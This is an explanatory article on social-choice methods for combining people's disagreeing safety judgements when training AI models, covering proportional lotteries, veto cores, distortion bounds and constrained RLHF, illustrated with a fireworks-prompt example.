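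The limit on manipulation is useful here. Under the Borda count, 30 members of group A could make F win by falsely ranking C last. Under this rule, the same lie raises the refusal's lowest win rate to 0.49, and F's probability falls from 43% to 34%. Group D can still gain a little by falsely ranking F above C, which raises the refusal's probability from 16% to 19%, the highest the group can push it. But this lie also raises the probability of F, the answer they consider most dangerous, from 43% to 51%. The worst-case limit is much looser, and a group with 19% of the population could, in some other case, push its favourite to nearly 60%.

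The proportional guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of responses, so the limit is 2% with 100 responses. Near-duplicate responses also distort the rule's output. Suppose the list contains ten wordings of the full answer and annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each wording then has a lowest win rate of 0.5, and together they receive 88% of the probability, although only 51% of people want a full answer.

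Proportionality also rules out always choosing the Condorcet winner. In the example, such a rule gives F every time and leaves groups B and D with nothing. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each u by e^(su) before rescaling, where the developer chooses s. At s = 0 the policy is the one in the table, and as s grows it concentrates on the response with the highest u. At s = 10, the example gives F 55% of the time, C 44% and R less than 1%, so the smallest group loses its share first.

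Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people preferred the policy's choice to a film picked at random, and what fraction of its proportional share the worst-treated group received. Standard training scored 77.8% on the first measure and Nash learning 77.1%, but both gave at least one group none of its share. The proportional policy scored 59.9% and gave every group at least 49% of its share. Raising s moved the results steadily between these two sets of results. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under standard training, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the method with s = 1.

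The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, first on invented preferences about colours. The proportional policy won 62% of comparisons with the original model, and the worst-treated group received about 9% of its share. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, won 86% but left some group with almost none of its share. On a general set of instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, the differences were smaller. For groups that wanted different styles of answer, the worst-treated group's fraction of its share rose from 38% to 50%, while the win rate fell by less than one point. Kim and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that the method can scale, but none of their experiments involves safety judgements.

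### What randomising does to a safety dispute

With a proportional policy, some viewers in the film experiment miss a film they would have enjoyed more. For the fireworks prompt, such a policy gives the ignition figures in 51% of answers, although 49% of annotators find that answer unacceptable. The next table compares the policies by how often they give each response and by the share of annotators who, on average, find the answer unacceptable.

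| Policy | F | C | R | Find the answer unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Exactly proportional | 51% | 30% | 19% | 40% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 43% | 41% | 16% | 37% |
| Nash learning, penalty weight 0.1 | 42% | 49% | 8% | 34% |
| Standard training, β = 1 | 32% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 20% |

The policies designed to represent everyone do worse on this measure than standard training with a low β, which almost always gives the compromise. The proportionality axiom is based only on first choices, so it doesn't account for the 81 people who find C acceptable. Kim and colleagues suggest including lower-ranked preferences in future work.

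The proportional policy still seems fairer than letting one view settle every answer if the annotators disagree about values and nobody is mistaken, because it gives every group some influence. But giving group D a share of the answers does not give it a share of the protection it wants, since it wants nobody to receive help with the request.

A developer could make the random choice once per user, so that users couldn't get round the lottery simply by repeating the request. But under an exactly proportional policy, about half of all users would still receive the figures, and anyone refused could ask one of those users for them.

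### Randomising only among allowable responses

Defenders of randomisation can reply that this misapplies it, because the developer should first exclude every unallowable response and then use a lottery to divide the remaining answers between different views. Halpern and colleagues say something close to this about their ensembles. They don't think pairwise calibration is always appropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that refusing too much makes a system less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can be framed in a biased way.

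The reply works well for many disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that 20% of the disagreements they sampled from one dataset were about which of two refusals was better. If some people prefer a short refusal and others prefer one with an explanation, a policy can use each style some of the time without harming anybody. The same applies to advice about poetry and to fair summaries of several political positions.

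It assumes, though, that people can agree on what is allowable when they can't agree on what is best. In the fireworks example, the annotators disagree about what is allowable. If a response needs the approval of more than half of them, F passes with 51% and R fails with 49%, so the lottery would choose between the full answer and the cautious one. A stricter threshold would exclude F too, but choosing the threshold is a separate aggregation problem. Halpern and colleagues suggest that people may share an intuition about goals such as model safety, in contrast to questions that divide cultures and beliefs. The DICES and DIVE raters disagreed too much about safety for a developer to rely on a shared intuition.

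Using a lottery also assumes that if each response is allowable alone, any mixture of them is allowable too. This can fail when two partial answers each leave out a different step, because a user who receives both can put them together. A lottery makes this easier than a policy that always gives the same partial answer. The filter must also be reliable for every response on the list. If one of twenty allowed responses is dangerous and the policy gives all twenty equally often, a user who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing it.

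A safety dispute may remain even after perfect filtering. Suppose the developer excludes F. A maximal lottery then always gives C, which 81% of annotators prefer to R. A proportional policy gives C in 81% of answers and R in 19%. On average, 25% of annotators find its answer unacceptable, compared with 19% if it always gave C. The occasional refusals frustrate users in groups A and B. They also do little for group D, whose members think even general guidance is unsafe and would be satisfied only if the model always refused.

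## Collective consent: which responses a group should allow

A developer who filters out unacceptable responses before randomising needs a rule for which ones to remove, and a ranking doesn't provide one. A ranking always puts some response first, even if every annotator considers all of the responses dangerous, and it doesn't show where the dangerous ones begin. The scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model don't show this either, because only the differences between scores are meaningful.

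Many safety rules, like content policies, forbid some responses and leave the choice among the others to considerations such as usefulness. A rule that draws this boundary from people's judgements returns a set of allowed responses, which can contain all, some or none of the responses on a list. Conitzer and colleagues mention an Arrow-like theorem for rules that return sets, but it assumes that the rule chooses at least one response from every list, while a safety boundary may exclude them all.

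### Research for a gatekeeper

A British project called Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems studies rules of this kind. Markus Brill leads its team of six. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder sponsored by the British government, funds the project as part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that monitors other AI systems and keeps them within a safety specification.

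ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for research on how to decide what the specification permits, including how to combine the views of people who differ irreconcilably about acceptable risk. One suggestion was to ask people for risk curves, which experts in nuclear energy and aviation use to relate the frequency of accidents to the number of people they kill. ARIA chose six teams, including Brill's.

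The programme has since changed course. David Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA had planned to pay a special team to develop. ARIA cancelled that £18 million part of the programme and moved the money to tools for proving that software and other systems meet their specifications. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, gives a second reason, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. By September 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

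Ammann kept preference aggregation in the plan because specifications still reflect choices about acceptable risk. The project's rules don't need a gatekeeper, so a developer could use them to filter a chatbot's responses.

### What people report

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) sets out the project's theory of "collective consent". (This is a different team from Dong, Yu and Poupart, who studied the features of reward models.) Each person reports a value for every option and an approval set. The two reports must be consistent, meaning that each person has a cut-off and approves exactly the options they value at or above it. In the three-response example, the cut-off is 0.5 for everyone. The full answer F gets 51 approvals, the cautious answer C gets 81 and the refusal R gets 49.

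Asking people for both rankings and verdicts makes up for what each leaves out. The rules that Dong and colleagues recommend use only the order of each person's values, so they don't assume that a 0.9 from group A means the same as a 0.9 from group B. Verdicts have a milder version of this comparison problem, because a strict person and a lenient one may draw the line at different levels of danger, and the rules accept both verdicts without adjustment.

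Dong and colleagues recognise three reasons for withholding consent from an option:

- too few people approve it
- it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority
- a clearly better option is available.

Each allowed option has to survive these objections on its own, because any allowed option may later be chosen. Dong and colleagues also want the rule to identify the people or better options that led to each exclusion, so that outsiders can check it.

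### Too little support

The simplest rule allows an option if at least a fixed share of people, α, approve it. With a threshold of 50%, the rule allows F and C, while R falls one approval short. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that satisfy anonymity and three other axioms:

- Independence of other candidates: whether the rule allows an option depends only on who approves that option.
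- Approval monotonicity: an allowed option stays allowed if one more person comes to approve it.
- Equality: the rule treats two options alike if each person values them equally.

Independence means that whether the group allows an option can depend only on which people approve it, and anonymity means that it can depend only on how many do. Monotonicity implies that if some number of approvals is enough, any larger number is too, so there is a lowest sufficient number. Equality makes that number the same for every option.

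A developer who wants 80% approval for operational detail but only 50% for general guidance therefore has to give up equality. Independence is the more serious weakness. The rule counts the 49 people who disapprove of F, but it can't distinguish 49 people who share one grave objection from 49 who have mild, unrelated complaints. Raising the threshold to 60% would exclude F, but it would increase the influence of both kinds of objector equally.

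### Disproportionate cost to a minority

Veto power can protect groups whose members share an objection. It is the share of options that a group can exclude whatever everyone else reports. The idea grew out of a procedure called voting by veto, which the economist Dennis Mueller studied. Each voter makes one proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out one option each until one remains. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) points out two drawbacks. The result can depend on the order in which people vote, and there must be exactly one more option than there are voters.

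In 1981 Hervé Moulin, who also introduced phantom voters, solved both problems by giving the right of veto to groups in proportion to their size. The options that no group vetoes form the proportional veto core. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives the exact number of options that s voters out of n can veto on a list of m:

⌈m × s / n⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 voters and three options, a group of up to 33 people can veto nothing, a group of 34 to 66 can veto one option, and a larger group can veto two. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists applications to the siting of wind farms and the management of spent nuclear fuel.

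Moulin proved that his core always contains at least one option. He also proved that no rule can guarantee every group of s out of n people the power to exclude more than its proportional share of the options, s/n, without sometimes leaving none. For example, if 100 people split into two groups of 50 and each group could always exclude more than half the options, the two groups together could exclude every option.

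Dong and colleagues adapt the core so that nobody can help to block an option that they approve. Their version, the disapproval veto core, is easiest to understand in terms of a price. To block an option, a group must have enough weight to exclude it together with everything else that its members don't all prefer to it. Otherwise the model might respond with something that one of them likes no better. The price is the share of listed options that the group would have to exclude, counting the option itself. A group S blocks the option if every member disapproves of it and

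|S| / n > price.

In the three-response example, the people who disapprove of each response share the same ranking of it against the others where it matters:

| Response | Who disapproves | Price of blocking it | Their share of the 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Groups B and D (49) | 1/3 (F alone) | 0.49 | Blocked |
| C | Group D (19) | 2/3 (C and F) | 0.19 | Allowed |
| R | Group A (51) | 1/3 (R alone) | 0.51 | Blocked |

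The disapproval veto core therefore allows only C. Groups B and D disagree about whether C is acceptable, but both rank F last, which is enough for a joint veto. Group A uses the same right to block the refusal. The theory treats a refusal like any other response, so a developer who wants the model to always be free to refuse has to add that exception explicitly.

The strongest argument for the disapproval veto core is a theorem by Dong and colleagues, which shows that, under some further conditions, protecting minorities in the most extreme case commits a designer to protecting them in ordinary cases. Suppose the designer wants a minority that approves of nothing, and whose ranking is the exact reverse of everyone else's, to be able to block its worst options in proportion to its size. Suppose also that whether a group can block an option depends only on its own members' judgements, and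 that the group keeps this ability when a member comes to prefer more options to the blocked one, or approves more options without changing their verdict on the blocked one. Any rule with these properties must block everything that the disapproval veto core blocks.

The disapproval veto core can still allow an option that nobody approves. Suppose three annotators judge three useful answers and a lecture. Each annotator ranks a different useful answer last, ranks the lecture just above it, and approves the other two. Each has a third of the total weight, which is enough to block one of the four options alone, so each blocks the answer they ranked last. Only the lecture remains, although all three annotators disapprove of it and two approved each of the blocked answers. Moulin's original core gives the same result, because it guarantees that at least one option remains but not that people find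 it acceptable.

### A clearly better option

Allowing a response that some people reject is hard to justify when another has everyone's approval. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an axiom that a rule must allow exactly the options everyone approves, if there are any. They satisfy it with the disapproval Smith set, which compares options in pairs. A person supports one option over another if they approve only that one, or if they disapprove of both and rank it higher. Someone who approves both is not counted in that comparison. The set contains every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of majority wins or ties.

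Leaving out people who accept both responses reverses the result between F and C. F wins an ordinary majority vote by 51 to 49, but everyone in group A approves both, so C now wins by 49 to 0. C also beats R by 51 to 19, because group B accepts both C and R. The disapproval Smith set therefore contains only C.

The axiom about unanimous approval is less attractive in large groups. If all 100 people in a group approve a bland response and 99 approve a much more useful one, the axiom excludes the useful one. The axiom is also sensitive to mistakes. If each person independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable response, a response that all 100 people find acceptable will be approved unanimously only about 37% of the time.

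### Weighting vetoes by approval

A designer could combine minority protection with majority support by increasing everyone's veto power. Suppose each person's weight counts double, so that a group S of the n people can block an option when 2|S|/n exceeds the blocking threshold. The threshold is never more than 1, so more than half the people can always block an option they disapprove of. However, doubling the weights also doubles the veto power of every small group.

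Dong and colleagues prefer to measure a group against the number of people who approve the option. In the approval-weighted veto core, a group S blocks an option if every member disapproves of it and

|S| / (number of people who approve it) > price.

An option that nobody approves doesn't qualify. If more than half the people disapprove of an option, they outnumber its supporters, so the left-hand side is greater than 1 and they can block it whatever their rankings. A smaller group finds it hardest to block an option when everybody else approves of it. The option then has n − s supporters, so a group of s people has a guaranteed veto power of s/(n − s).

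| Group's size out of 100 | Disapproval veto core, s/n | Approval-weighted core, s/(n − s) | Doubled weights, 2s/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 19 | 19% | 23.5% | 38% |
| 33 | 33% | 49% | 66% |
| 49 | 49% | 96% | 98% |

This rule gives small groups little more power than the disapproval veto core does, but it lets a group just short of half exclude almost every response. By Moulin's bound, a rule that gives groups this much veto power must sometimes return an empty set. In the lecture example, this rule rejects all four responses.

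In the three-response example, the approval-weighted core allows only C. Group D's 19 members have no guaranteed veto, because 19% and 23.5% are both less than one-third (one option out of three). They can still block F by themselves under the approval-weighted core, because only 51 people approve F and 19/51 is more than one-third. To block C, they would need a weight of more than two-thirds, but they have only 19/81, or 0.23. Group D would have to grow to 41 people to block C, compared with 67 under the disapproval veto core.

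The approval-weighted core also behaves better when more people take part. Under the disapproval veto core, new objectors can weaken the existing objectors' veto. Suppose 47 people join the 100, all of whom approve only the refusal but rank F above C. They all disapprove of F, yet their arrival reduces groups B and D from 49% of the total to exactly a third, so the veto fails. A coalition that included the newcomers would have to be twice as large to block F, because they don't prefer C to F, and it would still be slightly too small. The rule now allows F, although only 35% of people approve it. This can't happen under the approval-weighted core, because extra objectors don't increase the number of people who approve F.

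The next table, which follows the comparison in the paper, gives each rule's guarantees for minorities of s people out of n:

| Rule | Guaranteed veto power | Minimum approval | Allows only unanimously approved options when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold | 0 | 50% | No |
| Disapproval veto core | s/n | 0 | No |
| Doubled weights | 2s/n | 50% | No |
| Approval-weighted veto core | s/(n − s) | 50% | No |
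| Disapproval Smith set | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Approval-weighted core, then Smith set | s/(n − s) | 50% | Yes |

Only the last rule accounts for all three reasons for withholding consent. It first applies the approval-weighted core, then keeps the disapproval Smith set of the remaining options. No equally natural version of the approval-weighted core is known for standards stricter than 50%, and Dong and colleagues leave open whether one exists for a two-thirds majority.

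*k-Approval Veto* (2025) proposes a family of intermediate rules that use only rankings. The rules take account of how many people rank each option among their top k choices. Raising k from 1 to the total number of options moves the rule from majority power towards Moulin's full protection of minorities.

### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the rules on 1,048 sets of judgements from five sources. Nine came from surveys of voters in political elections and 600 from standard random models of opinion. Another 60 came from 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys. A further 60 came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about which people an autonomous car should spare, with 137 countries as the voters.

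The remaining 319 came from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset and the only one of the five about AI responses. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts, with four responses to rank for each prompt. Participants could also mark responses as unacceptable. The prompts cover contested subjects such as universal basic income and a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. Dong and colleagues kept only prompts for which somebody had objected to a response.

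| Rule | Allowed a response without majority approval | Allowed a response that a proportional veto would block | Allowed a response without unanimous approval although another had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Disapproval veto core | 52 | 0 | 154 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 132 |
| Disapproval Smith set | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
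| Smallest total shortfall | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers are out of 319, and the last is out of the 175 prompts with a unanimously approved response. The final rule, which the paper includes for comparison, adds up how far each response falls below people's cut-offs and allows the response with the smallest total.

Dong and colleagues proved most of the zeros in advance, so those figures mainly confirm that the program works. On about one prompt in six, the 50% threshold allowed a response that some group was large and united enough to block. About as often, the disapproval veto core allowed a response that most people rejected. The shortfall rule did nearly as well as the best rule, but it gives minorities no guarantee.

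The paper also measures how close each response is to a veto. The measure is the smallest factor by which everyone's weight would have to be multiplied for some group to be able to block the response under the disapproval veto core. In the fireworks example, the factor is 0.68 for F, so its opponents could block it with about two-thirds of their actual weight. It is 3.5 for C, so group D could not block it even if everyone's weight tripled.

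On other data the disapproval veto core performed much worse, allowing options without majority approval in all the political, kidney and Moral Machine cases. In the typical political case, the least popular option it allowed had the approval of only 4% of voters. The 50% threshold allowed options open to a proportional veto in 37 of the 60 kidney cases but in none of the political or Moral Machine cases. How often a rule fails therefore depends heavily on the kind of disagreement. When everyone's weight was doubled, removing some of the people who disapproved of an allowed option could perversely lead the rule to block it. Dong and colleagues found this in 56 of the 60 kidney cases and 31 of the 319 CoVal cases.

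These data only loosely resemble safety decisions. In the kidney and Moral Machine cases, nobody said which options were acceptable. Dong and colleagues generated the options at random and inferred the approvals from people's or countries' priorities. CoVal participants did judge responses themselves, but marking a response as unacceptable was optional, and the analysis counts every unmarked response as approved. A participant who skipped the question is therefore counted as approving every response, which inflates approval and weakens vetoes.

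The samples are also small. If a thousand people each see up to 20 prompts, each of the 986 prompts that Hitzig and colleagues kept is seen by at most about 20 people on average. With 20 people and four responses, six people who share a worst response can block it. A group that makes up 19% of the population isn't entitled to such a veto, but about one in six random samples of 20 would include at least six of its members.

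### Vetoes and the list of responses

A group's veto power is a share of the options on a list, so whoever writes the list can change what the group can block. The table shows how large this effect can be for the same 100 annotators, who see no difference between two wordings of a refusal.

| Responses on the list | 50% threshold | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted core | Disapproval Smith set |
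|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, C and R | F, C | C | C | C |
| F and R | F | F | None | F |
| F, C, R and a nonsense reply | F, C | F, C | C | C |
| F, C and nine wordings of R | F, C | R (all nine) | None | C |

In the third row, everybody ranks the nonsense reply last and disapproves of it, yet adding it makes the disapproval veto core allow the full answer, F. Groups B and D would now have to exclude both F and the nonsense reply, which make up half the list, and at 49% of the people they are too few to do so. The approval-weighted core is much less sensitive to such additions and would still block F until the list contained 48 nonsense replies.

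The nine refusals in the last row have the opposite effect. Group D prefers all nine to C, so it needs to exclude only two responses out of 11 to get rid of C, and 19% of the people are enough. The disapproval veto core then allows only refusals, which most people reject, and the approval-weighted core allows nothing. A model has to do something even when the allowed set is empty, and the theory doesn't specify what. (How often such vetoes would push a model into refusing is part of the cost of protecting minorities.)

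Dong and colleagues varied the length of the list from 5 to 50 options and found that the share allowed by either veto core hardly changed. But they drew the options from the same random models each time, whereas a language model that produces many refusals and few cautious answers changes the mix of options as well as the length of the list.

One remedy is to measure options by something other than their number. The weights that Procaccia and colleagues use to share influence among similar responses could serve here too. With the earlier weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ for F, C and R, the disapproval veto core again allows only C, and rewording the refusal changes almost nothing. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric body, and the paper measures sets of policies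 by volume instead of counting them. Dong and colleagues also allow for such continuous sets of options, but computing the whole allowed set for them is an open problem, and its boundary can be intricate.

Volume depends on how somebody describes the options, so using it doesn't make the choice neutral. If useless responses that everyone rejects fill most of the space, a minority uses up its veto power on those first, as it does on the nonsense reply in the table.

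### When people misreport their verdicts

Dong and colleagues assume that people report honestly and leave incentives to misreport for future work. The theorems on misreporting in single-winner elections don't apply directly to allowed sets, but the fireworks example shows that misreporting is still a problem there.

With a 50% threshold, the rule allows both F and C. If 32 members of group A pretend to disapprove of C, its approvals fall to 49 and the rule allows only F, so the model has to give group A's favourite. Under the approval-weighted core, group A gains nothing from this lie, because groups B and D still block F and the false verdicts block C, so neither response is allowed.

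But the approval-weighted core gives cautious minorities an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose seven people move from group B to group D, which then has 26 members. If everyone reports honestly, C is still allowed, because group D would have to exclude both C and F to block it. That requires a weight of two-thirds, and group D has only 26/74, or 0.35. If all 26 falsely claim to prefer the full answer (the most dangerous response) to the cautious one, the required weight falls to one-third and they can block C. No response is then allowed, so if the developer's fallback is to refuse, group D gets its favourite response.

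A tolerant person has a simpler incentive to misreport, which needs no coordination, because approving a response means giving up any part in vetoing it. People who understand this may mark a response as unacceptable when they merely prefer another.

### Verdicts on new responses

All these rules apply to a list that everyone has judged, but a chatbot keeps writing new responses. Asking better questions can reduce the number of judgements needed, and another paper from Brill's project, *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), studies how to use queries to learn which lotteries people find acceptable. A developer would still have to predict what people think of responses the model hasn't written yet.

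Prediction errors tend to weaken vetoes, because a coalition needs members who all appear to agree. A member of group B or D counts against the full answer, F, only if the developer's system correctly predicts that this person disapproves of F and prefers both C and R to it. If each prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, about 36 of the 49 people remain in the coalition, which is just above the 34 that the disapproval veto core requires for a veto. At 85% accuracy only about 30 remain, so the rule allows the ignition figures. The approval-weighted core tolerates more error here, because even 30 people are well over a third of the 51 who approve of F.

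The developer could instead train a classifier directly on the group's decisions and skip the individual predictions. But under the veto cores and the Smith set, a response has no fixed label to learn, because its label depends on the other responses in the list. The cautious answer is acceptable on a list with one refusal but unacceptable under both veto cores on a list with nine. The approval threshold avoids this problem because it is applied to each response separately, but it also lets 51 people allow the full answer over the shared objection of the other 49.

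## Fair treatment of groups and the strength of a safety guarantee

A developer who protects objecting groups also has to state what the finished model guarantees. A usable guarantee specifies a limit, such as "no response that more than 30% of any group finds unacceptable", and whose judgement sets it. It also needs an error probability, because the developer tests only a sample of prompts and asks only a sample of people. The model must also keep answering. In the three-response example, no response meets the 30% limit, because groups B and D reject the full answer F, group D rejects the cautious answer C, and group A rejects the refusal R.

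A weaker limit might allow some response, but choosing one sensibly requires knowing how much each group would lose. Ordinary comparison data contain little of that information.

### What win rates leave out

Imagine two populations choosing between F and C. In the divided population, 60% of people value F more by 0.2, and the other 40% value C more by a full point because they think F could get someone killed. In the uniform population, everyone values F more, but only by 0.011. Suppose that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own values u:

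P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(u(x) − u(y))).

The number γ measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. At γ = 10, F wins 53% of comparisons in both populations. But switching from F to C would raise the average value by 0.28 in the divided population and lower it by 0.011 in the uniform one.

The difference disappears because the curve flattens. Someone who values C more by 0.3 already picks it 95% of the time, so a much stronger preference, even one based on fear of death, can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Halpern and colleagues note that win rates would reliably identify the response with the highest average value only if the chance of choosing a response increased linearly with the difference in value.

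### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage by dividing the best average value any policy could reach by the average value of the policy a training method produces. In the three-response example, a method that always gave F would have a ratio of 0.778 / 0.54, or 1.44. A method's distortion is the highest such ratio over all populations with values between 0 and 1, given unlimited data. The table shows how distortion grows when γ is large.

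| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training | At least about γ, at most of order γ² | Can grow exponentially in γ, or without bound |
| Nash learning | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |

The unbounded case arises when the two responses the developer picks for each comparison are correlated. For Nash learning, the exact factor is (γ/2) × (1 + e^−γ) / (1 − e^−γ). It equals 1.08 at γ = 1, 2.53 at γ = 5 and 5.0 at γ = 10, so the policy achieves at least 92%, 39% and 20% of the best average, respectively.

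The proof for Nash learning is short:

1. Suppose a person values the policy's response at u and the best policy's response at v. The person's margin is the chance of preferring the policy's response minus the chance of preferring the other. Straight lines above and below the Bradley–Terry curve show that this margin is at most 2γ(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(γ) − ½)/γ.
2. Averaging over people and responses replaces u with the policy's average value W, and v with the best average W*.
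3. No alternative beats the Nash policy on average, so its average margin is at least zero. Therefore W/4 ≥ ℓW*, which means that W is at least 4ℓ times the best average. The distortion factor is 1/(4ℓ).

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because their hesitation reveals a weak preference. Group A values F and C almost equally. At γ = 5 its members would pick F only 62% of the time, while group B would pick C about 99% of the time. C would then beat F by 61% to 39%, and Nash learning would always give C. F recovers its majority only when γ exceeds about 34. The argument therefore depends on annotators wavering when they care little, but an annotator who follows a written guideline might pick F every time.

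These are also worst-case results. If everyone in the example always chooses their preferred response, Bradley–Terry training selects C, the best response on average, while Nash learning selects F. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential bound for training that clips extreme rewards and calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". It concentrates on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the starting model produces. The exponential bound shows what can go wrong, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen in any particular training run.

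### One comparison per person, or two

A group can do badly even when the average is high. To find such groups, a developer has to know how values vary between people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per annotator can't show this variation.

Their counterexample uses two populations of annotators. In the first, half want as much caution as possible and half want as little. In the second, people split evenly over formal and informal language. Every comparison ends 50–50 in both populations, so their win rates are identical. But a very cautious answer would please half of the first population and appal the other half, while nobody in the second would mind it.

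Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. Each annotator sees two pairs, each with a more cautious and a less cautious answer, and the formality of the answers varies at random. If people disagree about caution, half the annotators choose the more cautious answer both times and half choose the less cautious answer both times. If they disagree about formality instead, each of the four possible patterns of choices appears a quarter of the time.

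The mathematical version uses the linear model again, with a list of weights θ for each annotator. The developer asks about random directions q in the space of features and records 1 if the annotator prefers to move in that direction, and 0 otherwise. For a known constant c, averaging over the directions gives

average of (answer × q) = cθ,

average of (answer₁ × answer₂ × q₁q₂ᵀ) = c²θθᵀ.

Averaging the first line over annotators gives the average weights, which are enough to find the response with the highest average value. The second line gives the variance of each response's value but requires two answers from the same person. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, though estimating its finer details takes more data. One graded question that records only strong preferences also works.

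These results need strong conditions. Values must be linear in known features, and the developer must be able to write pairs of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Every annotator's weights must also have the same length, so nobody cares more in total than anyone else. This equal-length assumption explains why one comparison identifies the average here but not in the setting that Gölz and colleagues study. It also rules out the case of the 40% with a mortal fear of F, because the problem there was how strongly they felt.

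The developer must also keep each person's answers together. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much preferences vary between users. M-estimators, which include Bradley–Terry training, fit a model by minimising a total loss over the data. Gölz and colleagues find that extra comparisons per person don't remove the γ/2 bound for Borda or maximal lotteries, which use only the pooled results. Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to get information, such as asking people to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to choose.

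One way to use the spread, suggested by Ge and colleagues, is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 1, C ranks first in the three-response example with a score of 0.45, ahead of R at 0.16 and F at 0.07. Under the rule that protects the lowest value, R ranks first instead.

Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal some egalitarian aims. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a task with two goods and two recipients, where each question asks who should get one of the goods. Someone who only wants the goods spread evenly has no reason to favour either recipient on either question. An annotator who objects when the same community always receives the needless refusals is in a similar position, because each comparison covers a single prompt.

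### A floor for the worst-off group

Max-min training tries to protect groups by changing what the policy maximises. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed it for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Each group g has its own reward model r_g, and training looks for the policy π that does best for whichever group does worst:

maximise over π the minimum over g of the average of r_g.

In the three-response example, the best policy gives F 26% of the time, C 21% and R 53%. Every group then gets an average value of about 0.553, whereas always giving C leaves group D with 0.1. But a user who asks five times has a 78% chance of receiving F, the ignition figures, at least once, so guaranteeing each group a minimum average value does not rule out an output that a group finds unsafe.

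Excluding F beforehand would lower the worst-off group's value by only 0.003. A policy that gives C and R half the time each provides 0.55 to groups A and D and 0.8 to group B, which raises the average over all 100 people from 0.553 to 0.625. Strict max-min training would still give out the figures a quarter of the time, because it maximizes the lowest value regardless of the average.

A developer can instead set a floor for one group and maximise the average subject to it. Without a penalty for drift, the best policies for group D are:

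| Floor for group D | C | R | Group A's value | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.778 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 0.59 | 0.642 |

Each extra 0.1 for group D lowers the overall average by 0.034. With the floor of 0.5, group D still gets an answer it considers unsafe more than half the time.

### Training with a constraint

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study this kind of floor. An "oracle" here is a source of comparison labels, such as the general population or a protected group. With r₁ as the reward for the main population, r₂ as the reward for the protected group and β as the weight on drift, the problem is:

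maximise the average of r₁ − β · KL(π ‖ π_start), subject to the average of r₂ being at least J.

They had no new data to collect during training, so the method starts from a fixed set of comparisons that both populations have labelled:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to each population's labels.
2. Choose a number λ, the weight on the protected group, starting at 0.
3. Compute the best policy for the combined reward r₁ + λr₂, as in ordinary RLHF.
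4. Raise λ if the group's average is below J, lower it if the average is above J, and repeat from step 3.

Suppose β is 0.1, the starting model gives each of the three responses equal probability, and the floor for group D's average is 0.5. With r₁ as the average over all 100 people and λ at 0, the policy gives C 88% of the time and group D's average is 0.13. When λ reaches about 0.32, group D's average reaches 0.5 and the policy gives F 3% of the time, C 52% and R 45%. Searching for this λ is simple because group D's average never falls as λ rises.

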